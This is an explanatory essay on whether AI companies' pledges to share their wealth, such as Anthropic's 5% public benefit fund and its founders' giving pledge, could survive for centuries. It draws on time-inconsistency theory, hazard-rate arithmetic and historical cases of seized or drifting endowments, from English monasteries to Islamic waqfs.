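# Can promises to share AI's benefits last for centuries?

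## What is being promised and how a long promise fails

A benefit-sharing promise is a commitment to give people outside a company or government a share of the wealth or services that artificial intelligence (AI) produces. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made one in October 2026. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out a plan to put 5% of the company's shares into a fund that might support charities or pay "specific populations" directly. At the price Anthropic set for its stock-market launch a month later, the stake was worth about $70 billion, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). A pledge like this leaves open whether anyone will still honour it in 100 or 200 years.

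Those dates are less far-fetched than they look. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI present wealth-sharing as an answer to the disruption AI could bring to jobs and livelihoods. If the disruption is temporary, a promise that lasts fifteen years may be enough. But if AI takes over most paid work for good, people will need a share of its output in place of wages for as long as humanity exists. The promise would then have to outlive everyone who made it, and quite possibly the company as well.

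### Money, assets and conduct

Announcements about sharing AI's wealth tend to mix promises to pay money, to hold assets for someone, and to govern a company in a certain way. It helps to consider them separately because they fail in different ways.

Someone who promises to pay keeps the wealth for now and owes part of it later. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, noted that the company's stock-market filing describes this pledge as voluntary and revocable. Four weeks later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the same pledge at $112 billion, because its value moves with the share price. A government bond is also a promise to pay, but it names a sum and a date. A lender who goes unpaid can also sue or refuse to lend again, while nobody has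 comparable power to enforce the founders' pledge.

A promise to hold assets works differently, because the promiser sets the wealth aside at the start. Keeping the promise later requires no further sacrifice, and breaking it means taking something back. In October the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's announcement reflected "an intention to do things in the future". That was fair then, but by 19 November the company had moved the shares into the fund, 日本時事新聞 reported. Anthropic still controls the assets, though, because it wholly owns the fund, and its board decides on payouts until it approves a separate system of governance.

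Promises about governance involve no sum of money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, that purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as leaving "wiggle room".

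A breach of the board's promise to balance the public purpose against other interests is harder to identify than a missed payment, which has a date. A board that gives the purpose a tenth of the weight it once had is still balancing, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives. Yet the other promises depend on this one. The fund's shares carry no votes, so their value in a century depends on how other people run the company.

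### Why a sincere promise can still fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe the promiser will keep once doing so requires a sacrifice. Such commitments are hard to make because of what economists call time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to carry out later.

Suppose a small AI firm has a one in a hundred chance of someday earning a $1 trillion windfall, and promises the public 10% of it (all the figures here are invented). If people believe the promise, the firm benefits straight away because regulators are gentler and good staff are easier to hire. Say this is worth $5 billion. The expected cost of the promise is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the firm's expected net gain is $4 billion.

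When the windfall arrives, the firm has long since spent the $5 billion of goodwill, and keeping its word costs $100 billion. If breaking it costs $20 billion in lawsuits and lost reputation, the firm saves $80 billion by breaking it. But anyone can do this sum on the day of the announcement, and people who do it will give the firm no credit for the promise. The firm then loses the $4 billion gain it could have had, because it stayed free to change its mind. It would do better to sign an enforceable contract that raises the cost of breaking its word above $100 billion, or to put the shares beyond its control while they are still cheap.

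The early gains are real. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". The companies may be entirely sincere, but they still gain from their promises long before they bear the cost of keeping them.

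The classic treatment is by Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, who wrote about governments. In their two-period case a policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. Everyone agrees on the objective, S. A policy is consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given what has already happened, and the policymaker will choose all later policies by the same test. A policymaker who reaches the second period therefore picks π₂ so that

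(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that is best from the start has to satisfy a longer condition, whose left-hand side has one more term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term measures how the expected second-period policy changes what people do in the first period, and how much that change matters. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so the policymaker ignores the term. Unless the term is zero, the result is worse by the policymaker's own standard. The AI example fits if the firm's profit replaces the social objective, with π₂ as the payout and x₁ as the early goodwill.

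Kydland and Prescott gave an everyday example. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain says it will build no dams there. But people know that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem arises even without a greedy ruler or citizens with conflicting goals. Good character at the top is therefore weak protection for a benefit-sharing promise, because a kind and intelligent board in 2126 may find a use for the money that seems better than the one its predecessors announced.

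The best argument against binding promisers is that a rigid promise can outlive its usefulness, so changing it might be right. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it explained that it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could adjust between forms of giving. But a contract can allow for changed circumstances and still forbid the promiser to keep the money, which is the change that matters most.

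Reputation can partly substitute for a contract. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withdraw its patent protection, but that few people would seriously consider doing so because the incentive to invent depends on that protection. A government that will need to borrow again next year has a similar reason to repay its debts. An AI company has a much weaker reason to keep its promises after an enormous windfall, because it may then need very little from the public.

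States face the temptation as well. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists tax policy among the fields in which the idea has mattered most. A government that wants data centres has good reason to promise their owners light taxes, but much less reason to keep that promise once the data centres are built. A fund for the public therefore needs protection from at least two parties, the company that set it up and the state that governs them both.

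### Four ways to fail

A promise fails most plainly when a state, or whoever has displaced it, seizes the assets without full payment. Seizures are usually dated and documented, which makes them the easiest failures to count and probably leads people to fear them too much relative to other failures.

Taking only part of what was promised is less noticeable. It can be done through a tax or through inflation, which Kydland and Prescott described as a tax on reserves and currency. If a promise is for a fixed sum of money each year and prices rise 2% a year, the payment is worth 14% of its original value after a century and 2% after two, even though the promiser has paid in full every year. Shares offer some protection against inflation, but the company can dilute them by issuing new ones. If the number of shares grows 2% a year and the fund receives none of the new ones, a 5% stake shrinks to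 1.9% in fifty years. This does the fund no harm if buyers pay a fair price for the new shares, since the company then owns more, but if insiders get them cheaply, value passes from the fund to the insiders.

A long promise can also fail through purpose drift, in which the money survives but the original promise is lost. The wording of a purpose can change within a few years. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's corporate documents and found that the 2021 text promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity". It is hard to name anyone who lost by the change. The more serious problem is that both phrases are so broad that they can hardly drift, because they commit no one to much and it is hard to name a use of money that either would rule out.

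Finally, a promise can fail without bad faith if the institution that owes it, or the one that enforces it, ceases to exist. A fund made up of one company's shares ends when the company does. If the company survives, the promise still depends on courts that recognise the fund's title and on a state that backs the courts. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so a claim on it in 2226 assumes that Delaware, or a successor that honours its charters, still exists.

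### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that a promise still in force fails. If λ is 1%, the promise has a 99% chance of surviving any given year and a 0.99^t chance of surviving t years. For small rates, the chance of surviving t years is very nearly exp(−λt), the usual formula for survival under a constant hazard.

| Hazard rate per year | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
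|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 37% | 14% | 2% | 0.005% |

Small differences in a promise's yearly risk of failure matter a great deal over two centuries. A promise with a 99% chance of surviving each year is more likely than not to fail within seventy years. To have a 90% chance of lasting until 2226, a promise needs a risk of failure of about 0.05% a year, which is an average of one failure every 1,900 years.

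Hazards also add up. Suppose seizure, ruinous taxation, drift and institutional collapse each carry an independent risk of 0.25% a year. Any one alone would leave a promise with a 61% chance of surviving 200 years. Together they carry a risk of about 1% a year, which lowers that chance to 14%. Removing one danger completely, say with a perfect legal defence against seizure, would raise it only to 22%.

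The formula's weak point is its assumption that the hazard is constant. Wars and revolutions cause many failures at once, and the example of the firm implies that an AI promise is in most danger just after the windfall arrives. When the hazard varies, the chance of survival depends on its sum over all the years, so a short period of high hazard can do as much damage as a very long period of low hazard. Ten years at 5% a year cut the chance of survival to 61%, as do five centuries at 0.1%. Nobody knows the true rate either, and averaging the chance of survival over several possible rates gives a different answer from using their mean.

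A promise can stay in force for centuries while paying almost nothing, so its credibility over a long period depends on both the probability that it survives and the share of the promised value that reaches the intended recipients if it does. Seizure, collapse and a complete change of purpose lower the probability of survival, while taxes, inflation, dilution and partial drift from the original purpose lower the share.

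Multiplying the chance that a promise delivers by the fraction of its value it would deliver gives the expected share. This is useful for comparing promises, but it hides differences in the risk of receiving nothing. An 80% chance of delivering a quarter of the promised value and a 25% chance of delivering four-fifths both give an expected share of 20%. People will probably receive something under the first promise, though far less than they were told to expect, while under the second they will probably receive nothing. The second is much worse for anyone who has come to depend on the money in place of wages.

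## How to estimate survival rates from the historical record

Researchers can estimate a hazard rate from history by dividing the number of failures by the number of institution-years, the total time the institutions existed and were at risk of failing. An endowment tracked for fifty years without failing adds fifty institution-years. One that collapses in its twentieth year adds twenty institution-years and one failure.

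Often nobody wrote down when each institution failed, and historians know only how many of a group are left. If a share S survives after t years, rearranging the constant-hazard formula gives

λ = −ln(S)/t.

Suppose donors founded 100 endowments in 1800, and 40 still existed in 2000. If the hazard rate was constant, it was λ = −ln(0.4)/200, or about 0.46% a year. Dividing the 60% that failed by 200 years gives only 0.3%, because it counts all 100 endowments as at risk for the whole period, a total of 20,000 institution-years. At a constant hazard, the endowments would have existed for only about 13,100 institution-years in total, and 60 failures in 13,100 institution-years is 0.46% a year. If the endowments failed independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35% to 0.60%.

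A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If institutions fail at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing no failures in N institution-years is exp(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. A record with no failures therefore rules out rates above 3/N with 95% confidence. Thirty funds that have each lasted fifty years without failing give an upper limit of 0.2% a year, which still allows a one in three chance of failure within two centuries. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% a year would take 6,000 institution-years without a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have existed for about seventeen years between them, so even a record with no failures would only rule out rates above 18% a year.

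Humanity itself has survived much longer. In a comment on Dickens's *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), an essay on how quickly donors should spend their money, a reader cited a calculation based on our species having lasted at least 200,000 years. It put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long at the lower rate, and less than a one-in-a-million chance at the higher one. An obvious weakness of this estimate is that nobody would be here to make it if humanity had died out.

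### Forgotten failures

The same problem affects more ordinary records, because people remember the institutions that survived. If a historian finds all 40 survivors among the 100 endowments but only 20 of the 60 that failed, the survival share looks like two-thirds, and the estimated hazard drops from 0.46% to 0.20% a year. The underestimated rate implies a 36% chance of surviving 500 years, while the true rate implies about 10%.

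Lists of very old companies leave out the ones that failed. The Long Now Foundation's *the data of long lived institutions* reports that 23% of the oldest surviving firms are in the alcohol industry. Perhaps brewing is a safe trade, or perhaps people have founded a great many breweries, but we can't tell without knowing how many failed. Survival looks much worse in data that include the companies that disappeared. Among more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009, the typical half-life was about ten years, which is a hazard of about 7% a year. Many of those companies disappeared through mergers, in which shareholders get paid, so the figure overstates the danger to a fund that holds shares.

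The best way to avoid counting only survivors is to start from a list made before the outcome was known, such as a tax register, and follow every institution on it. If an institution first appears in the record when it is already a century old, its first hundred years shouldn't count as time at risk, because it had to survive them to be recorded.

### One conquest, many endowments

The formulas above treat each institution as a separate trial. But a conquest or a revolution can end thousands of endowments in the same year, and counting them as thousands of trials makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

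Survival rates were the crux of an online debate about whether a charity could invest for centuries. A sceptic cited an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, or 4.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 120 centuries would be 1 in 10^240. The sceptic also pointed out that very few of the Islamic world's many thousands of waqfs, or perpetual charities, survive.

The economist Philip Trammell replied with an imaginary case in which waves of expropriation strike a region at a rate of 0.5% a year, and each wave takes everything. A waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a billion-dollar waqf were split into a billion one-dollar waqfs, they would all survive or all fail, so the chance that any remained after a thousand years would still be 0.7%. An observer who found no survivors and treated the waqfs as independent would conclude that the hazard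 was above 2% a year, over four times the true rate.

The sceptic answered that the waqfs had separate managers and assets, and that if they all failed, "the percentage is what it is". That percentage accurately describes what happened, but it's a weak guide to the underlying rate. In Trammell's case, the chance of finding no survivors is 99.3% if the hazard is 0.5% a year and almost 100% if it is 5%, so finding none barely helps distinguish between the two rates. Even at 0.05% a year, the chance of finding none would be 39%.

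Real endowments fall between these extremes, since some failed alone and others failed together. Statisticians roughly correct for this by treating n institutions whose outcomes have an average correlation of ρ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand endowments provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

To estimate the shared part of the risk, it makes more sense to count waves of seizures than the endowments they destroyed. If a region goes 200 years before its first great seizure, the best estimate is one in 200, or 0.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013% to 1.8%. That interval is equally wide however many endowments the seizure destroyed.

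Correlation also reduces what a founder gains by spreading money across several funds. If ten funds in ten countries each have an independent annual hazard of 0.5%, the chance that at least one survives 200 years is 99%. If a single shared hazard of 0.5% ends all ten at once, the chance is 37%. The expected amount left is the same in both cases, but independent funds are much less likely to leave people with nothing.

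### Losing a little every year

Counts of failures also miss partial losses. Suppose one state takes 1% of a fund every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of seizing the whole fund and otherwise leaves it alone. After 200 years, the expected value of either fund is 13.4% of what it would have held untouched. The first fund is certain to have that amount, while the second most likely has nothing. A historian who studied 100 funds of the first kind over those 200 years would find no failures in 20,000 institution-years and would estimate the hazard at below 0.015% a year, even though the state had taken about 87% of the wealth.

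Dickens's expropriation rate excludes partial takings, including the American government's forced purchase of citizens' gold at below-market prices. A reader objected that two chances of losing half your assets should be about as bad as one chance of losing everything. Dickens replied that losing everything is infinitely bad in the standard economic model of risk aversion, but conceded that this was unrealistic. A more practical reply was that good investment returns can make up for a partial loss but not a total one, which leaves nothing to invest.

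Dickens also argued that average investment returns already reflect partial losses. This argument works for an investor who holds the whole market, but not for a fund that the state singles out, because a levy on one fund doesn't show up in any stock index. A fund of AI shares set aside for the public would be easy to single out, so its partial losses need to be estimated separately.

Partial drift can be measured where the records are good enough. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* combined a large archive of private foundations' tax returns with data on their donors. When a foundation's last living donor dies, the ratio of its administrative costs to its grants rises by about 12%, and the share of assets it spends each year falls by about 7%. A foundation that had been paying out 5% of its assets would then pay about 4.65%. None of these foundations has failed, and a lower payout leaves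 more in the fund for later. But the timing suggests that managers behave differently once no donor is left who remembers what the money was for.

### How long states last

States are the best-documented long-lived institutions, and most endowments depend on one. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to humanity, put the chance that a nation ceases to exist at about 0.5% a year. This estimate relies on lifetimes following an exponential distribution, which means the hazard is constant and an old state is no more likely to fall next year than a young one. According to Sivadas's *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Samuel Arbesman found this distribution in the lifetimes of empires in 2011, and Sandberg confirmed the result on other datasets. When the hazard is constant, it equals one divided by the average lifetime, so an average of 200 years gives 0.5% a year.

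Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, reached a similar figure from 87 civilisations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. The fitted hazard was constant at 0.35% a year. (Harper gives the half-life as 82 years, but a rate of 0.35% implies 198.) The fitted curve starts at 107 civilisations instead of 87, which suggests that fewer failed early on than a constant rate would predict.

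Larger datasets show the same thing more clearly. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, documented one in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. An analysis of 324 premodern states found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database, of 291 polities.

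If states do age, the average is misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual hazard climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.8% over a state's first 200 years and then stays there. A new state would have a 41% chance of lasting 200 years, but a state that had already lasted that long would have only a 20% chance of lasting another 200. The United States turned 250 this year, so a promise that depends on it would face the lower odds. But the states in the historical data are premodern, and nobody knows whether modern states age the same way.

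*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) is gloomier still. It fits the territory of fourteen empires to a single curve of rise, peak and decline, in which a growing burden of administration eventually outweighs the gains from expansion. The model is interesting but not much use for estimating a hazard. Every empire in the sample had already lost most of its territory, so the sample can't show how often that happens. The paper also excludes some abrupt losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822. That loss looks real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822, and excluding it matters because sudden losses are the greatest threat to a long promise.

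In these datasets, the end of a state can mean anything from a change of ruling elite to a collapse in which government and written records disappear. A new elite might leave an endowment untouched, or might seize it. The 0.5% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often a state's promises lapse.

### Estimates for funds

Dickens estimated the rate of expropriation separately from the rate of drift, using a yearbook of investment returns by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton that covers 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018. Two of them, Russia and China, had a nationwide expropriation. Over about 2,700 country-years, that is a rate of 0.07% a year, or 0.05% if countries are weighted by market size. Because there were only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the unweighted rate is wide, from about 0.01% to 0.27%.

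Dickens then suggested that the risk in developed countries was probably below 0.05%, because none of them had an expropriation in the sample. The rule for zero failures doesn't support a figure that low. Even if the other 21 countries had all been developed for the whole period, they would provide about 2,500 country-years, which gives an upper bound of 0.12%. The true rate may well be below 0.05%, but the argument for that has to rest on how those countries' institutions work.

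To estimate how often institutions fail through seizure or drift, Dickens relied on Trammell's self-described "cursory look" at foundations and similar institutions from the past thousand years. Trammell offered "a very tentative" rate of 0.5% a year for those that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values. Dickens thought Sandberg's figure for nations supported a similar rate, since most institutions don't last as long as nations but one designed to last might outlive its country. Two rough estimates of different things can easily produce the same round number, so the agreement is only limited support for the rate.

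A reader replied that Sandberg's figure was too optimistic, because many institutions have survived for centuries only by changing their values wholesale. The reader's example was the Catholic Church, which promotes quite different things now than it did in the eleventh century. On this view, the survival rate of institutions is an upper bound on the survival rate of their promises.

Individuals do far worse than foundations. Dickens cited surveys of people who had committed themselves to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. About 60% were still involved after four to five years in one survey, and 45% after five years in another. Dickens summarised this as a drift rate of about 10% a year, though the formula gives 11% and 16%. Some of the people counted as having left may only have stopped answering surveys, and wealthier donors drifted less in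 one survey. But Anthropic's founders made their giving pledge as individuals, so until they hand over the shares, these rates are a closer comparison than those for foundations.

The most pessimistic figure for mission-driven institutions comes from a dispute about whether to give now or later. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, $1 growing at 5% a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years. A 0.5% yearly chance of losing everything cuts the expected sum to about $6,000, and a 2% chance cuts it to about $300.

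In a discussion of an earlier MacAskill essay on whether the present is the most influential time in history, one participant doubted that the chance of losing such a fund was as high as 2% a year. A critic replied that no mission-driven group had ever achieved a rate that low. Asked for cases of appropriation, the critic said the problem was mainly drift. The critic's yearly rate was based on the share of resources that would still serve the founders' original mission a century later.

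The other side argued that a modern fund could do better by writing precise values into its constitution, choosing successors carefully and spreading its assets across countries. Benjamin Franklin's funds, by contrast, were meant to lend money to apprentices, a purpose that depended on the economy of the time. The critic replied that many earlier institutions had tried these things, including religious groups with explicit creeds and planned successions. The critic described beating the historical rate by a factor of ten as "unlikely to me, but not implausible".

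The critic was more convincing about the burden of proof, because anyone who expects a record-low rate should explain what will be different. But the 2% was a judgement, not a figure based on a published count, and the critic admitted that the sample of century-old foundations is tiny. Some drift is also an improvement, as when later trustees understand the problem better than the founders did.

The law may partly explain why there are so few cases. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies outlaw funds that accumulate for very long periods before giving. A fund that pays people every year would avoid these laws, but if it grew large enough, lawmakers could restrict it out of the same worry about concentrated private power. Historical endowments were mostly small, so their record may overstate how likely a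 fund worth tens of billions of dollars is to survive.

### The usable range

| What ends | Rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership, through nationwide seizure (Dickens) | 0.07% | 93% | 87% |
| An agrarian civilisation (Harper) | 0.35% | 70% | 50% |
| A nation (Sandberg), or a fund built to last (Trammell) | 0.5% | 61% | 37% |
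| A fund's original mission (the critic's threshold) | 2% | 14% | 2% |

The seizure rate covers only one danger, so it can't estimate whether a whole promise will survive. Adding Sandberg's 0.5% to Trammell's rate would count the fall of states twice, because Trammell's foundations already faced that danger. For a carefully designed fund, 0.5% a year is a reasonable starting point, and 2% is a reasonable pessimistic case if a change of purpose counts as failure. These rates put the chance of lasting 200 years between 2% and 37%, before allowing for partial losses.

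The range is wide, but it still rules out some estimates. For a promise to have a 90% chance of lasting until 2226, its hazard rate would have to be one-tenth of Trammell's, which was already based on institutions that were meant to last.

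## Endowments and charitable trusts: seizure and change of purpose

Endowments are the nearest precedent for a fund that is supposed to pay the public for centuries, because their founders gave the assets away at the start. Some have lasted since the Middle Ages. But governments have taken the property of hundreds or thousands of charities within a few years, and many of the charities they left alone came to serve people their founders did not intend to help.

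### Who owns a charity's property

In a trust, the trustees hold legal title to the property, so they can sell a field or vote a share. But they must use the property for the beneficiaries, and their personal creditors can't take it. A charitable trust serves a public purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's wholly owned fund doesn't yet separate ownership from benefit in this way.

The rule against perpetuities normally stops a family from tying up its property in a trust forever. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead Billionaires Whose Foundations Are Thriving Today Can Thank Henry VIII* (2023) gives the limit as 21 years after a death, though strictly the 21 years run from the death of someone who was already alive when the trust began. The rule keeps property in circulation and stops one generation from binding all later ones.

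Charities are exempt because the public gets something in return. Brody's *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* traces the exemption to an English statute of 1597, and a 1601 statute added a way to enforce charitable gifts. The government also had a practical motive, because war, disease and famine had strained England in the 1590s and private gifts could relieve the poor without higher taxes. A charitable corporation doesn't need the exemption, since it owns its property outright from the day of the gift.

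A fund that pays cash to everyone might not count as a charity. In 1951 Virginia's highest court ruled on a trust, created by a will, to pay young schoolchildren every Easter and Christmas. The court held that giving children money regardless of need was generous but not charitable, so the rule against perpetuities applied and the trust was void. A trust that paid every citizen the same dividend could be void for the same reason. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 40 American states had ended or limited the rule by 2022, which reduces the risk, though a founder would still need to choose the legal form carefully.

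Somebody also has to enforce the purpose, and in the United States this is usually the state attorney general. Brody explains that donors lose their legal rights over a gift once they have made it, so even a founder who sees trustees breaking the terms can't normally sue. Most beneficiaries can't either, because a group like "the poor of Boston" is too large and vague for any one member to have a special claim. England gave the founders of charitable corporations more power by letting them appoint a "visitor", and no court could overturn the visitor's rulings on the charity's internal rules. But in 1835 a member of an official inquiry complained that some visitors never looked at their charities, while their authority prevented the courts from intervening.

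Most American attorneys general are elected politicians with many duties besides defending charities. They also work for the state, which creates a conflict of interest when the state wants a charity's money.

Courts can also withdraw recognition from a whole type of gift. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract. The same year, it held that charitable trusts were invalid in states that had repealed the old English statute without replacing it. For a time, a charity's safety therefore depended on whether its founder had set up a corporation or a trust. The Court effectively reversed the second decision in 1844, but Virginia's legislature kept a restrictive policy well into the twentieth century.

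### Monasteries and chantries

*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) counts 825 monasteries in England and Wales in 1535. Together with the cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land. Henry VIII had dissolved all the monasteries by 1540.

Henry VIII took the monasteries by law. An Act of 1536, reprinted by The Anne Boleyn Files, gave him the houses with an income of no more than £200 a year. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Dissolution of the Monasteries*, 399 houses closed and another 67 paid a heavy fine to stay open, though they lasted at most four more years. The larger houses then signed deeds of surrender one by one, and an Act of 1539 confirmed the king's title to them. The text in Ramsey Abbey's *Act for the Dissolution of the Greater Monasteries* describes these surrenders as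 made "without constraint, coaction, or compulsion". This is hard to believe, because Henry's government had executed the strongest opponents of his supremacy over the Church, as EBSCO's *Henry VIII Dissolves the Monasteries* recounts.

The monks of Chertsey Abbey surrendered in July 1537 because they expected to reopen at another site. They moved there in December, but by June 1538 they had run out of money and had to surrender again, according to The National Archives' *The dissolution of the monasteries*.

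The official reason for the closures was misconduct, and royal inspectors accused some of the monks of Bath of having ten women each. Brody calls this a pretext. Henry needed money, and the monasteries' net income was more than three times that of the Crown's estates. His minister Thomas Cromwell wanted to keep the land as a permanent endowment for the Crown, but the endowment lasted only a few years because Henry sold much of the land to pay for his wars, usually for twenty times its annual income.

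The people best placed to resist did fairly well. Henry paid pensions to monks and nuns, with generous ones for abbots, and turned fourteen monasteries into cathedral foundations that employed the former monks. People who received monastic land were legally required to keep helping the poor, but most evaded this duty at least in part. Nobody negotiated for the poor, though they may not have lost much, since estimates of what monasteries spent on charity range from 3% to 11%, and private giving had made up the loss by the 1580s even after inflation. The donors who had paid for perpetual prayers were dead and received nothing.

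Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism after 1553 but couldn't recover the seized land, because many of its new owners sat in Parliament. Heldring and colleagues found that parishes with former monastic land later had more agricultural patents, higher wheat yields and more industry than other parishes, which they attribute to the land becoming easier to sell and free of some feudal tenancies. A state that seizes an endowment may therefore be able to point to real economic gains, even if none of them reaches the people the endowment was for.

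Chantries, which paid priests to say masses for the dead, came next. *London and Middlesex Chantry Certificate, 1548* (Kitching, 1980) distinguishes two Acts of Parliament. The Act of 1545 let Henry take chantries, colleges and hospitals whose managers had misused their funds, and it lapsed when he died in January 1547. The Act of late 1547 condemned prayers for the dead as superstition and abolished endowments for them, however well their managers had behaved. It protected schools, poor relief, cathedrals and corporations, and it no longer covered hospitals. It also gave pensions to priests whom the parishes didn't need. The traditional count is 2,374 chantries, 90 colleges and 110 almshouses, which Christian History Institute's *Destroying the Monasteries* calls almost certainly too low.

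Honest management was at least some defence under the first Act, but none under the second, which made the purpose itself the offence. Henry's will had asked for daily masses "so long as the world endured", and his son's government outlawed endowments of that kind within the year.

Kitching reports that London's trade companies feared for their non-religious endowments despite the protections, and in 1548 the Merchant Taylors spent £7 18s on a dinner for the royal commissioners. Nobody knows how many endowments their managers hid from the survey.

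### Why Oxford and Cambridge survived

The 1545 Act was broad enough to cover the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge. In *The University of Cambridge and the Chantries Act of 1545*, the historian Richard Rex re-examined the sources and found that the dates don't fit the traditional story, in which Cambridge saved itself by appealing to Henry's last queen, Katherine Parr. Before the Act passed, Henry already had in mind the new foundations that became Trinity College, Cambridge, and Christ Church, Oxford. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the research, friends at court also arranged for three Cambridge insiders to survey the university's colleges about a month before any known lobbying. Crumb argues in *Thomas Cromwell and the English Universities* that the greatest danger had come earlier, in the 1530s.

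The colleges had no legal defence that the monasteries lacked. They survived because Henry wanted educated clergy and a lasting memorial, and because their friends had influence with him. He endowed Trinity partly from monastic wealth. The 1547 Act then exempted the colleges by name. Because one king's preference saved all of them at once, their survival is much weaker evidence that endowments are safe than the number of surviving colleges suggests.

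If the closures of 1536 to 1547 count as one wave, England has had one great seizure of charitable property in the 960 years since the Norman Conquest. That is a rate of about 0.1% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003% to 0.6%. But England is probably a favourable case, because no foreign power has conquered it in that time.

### France and the waqfs

French revolutionaries took all of the Church's land in 1789, about 6.5% of the country according to Quartz's *Two centuries later, researchers say the French revolution was an act*. The National Assembly put Church property at the disposal of the nation by decree. Its supporters argued that the clergy had only managed the property for the public, so the nation could take over the job. The state was also close to bankruptcy and issued paper money backed by the land it planned to sell.

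In return, the Assembly promised to pay the clergy and to fund worship and poor relief, but five years later, in 1794, the government stopped paying the clergy. That year it also took the property of hospitals, which it had at first spared, though it later returned what it hadn't sold. When Napoleon made peace with the Church in 1801, the pope agreed to let the buyers of Church land keep it, much as Mary had done in England. As in England, there were economic gains. *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (Finley, Franck and Johnson, 2021) found higher farm productivity in 1841 and 1852 in districts where more land had changed hands.

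The usual endowment in the Islamic world was the waqf. A founder dedicated land or buildings to a purpose such as a mosque, a fountain or a soup kitchen, and a caretaker ran it under a judge's supervision. The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), described the waqf as a credible commitment between rulers and property owners. Rulers hesitated to seize property dedicated to God, so an owner could protect family wealth by founding a waqf and taking a salary as its caretaker, while the public got a service. Kuran cites estimates that waqfs held three-quarters of Turkey's arable land when the republic began in 1923 and an eighth of Egypt's cultivated land at about the same time.

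Owners gave up flexibility in exchange for this protection. The deed fixed what the waqf did, sometimes down to the number of staff and their pay, and later caretakers could change only what the founder had allowed. Because a waqf wasn't a legal person, it couldn't rewrite its own rules or merge with another, as a corporation can. If trade moved away from a town, a waqf that supported an inn for merchants had to keep supporting it. In Kuran's account, this rigidity made waqfs less useful as economies changed, and it encouraged caretakers and judges to get round the rules. It also weakened the case for leaving waqfs alone when modernising states wanted their income.

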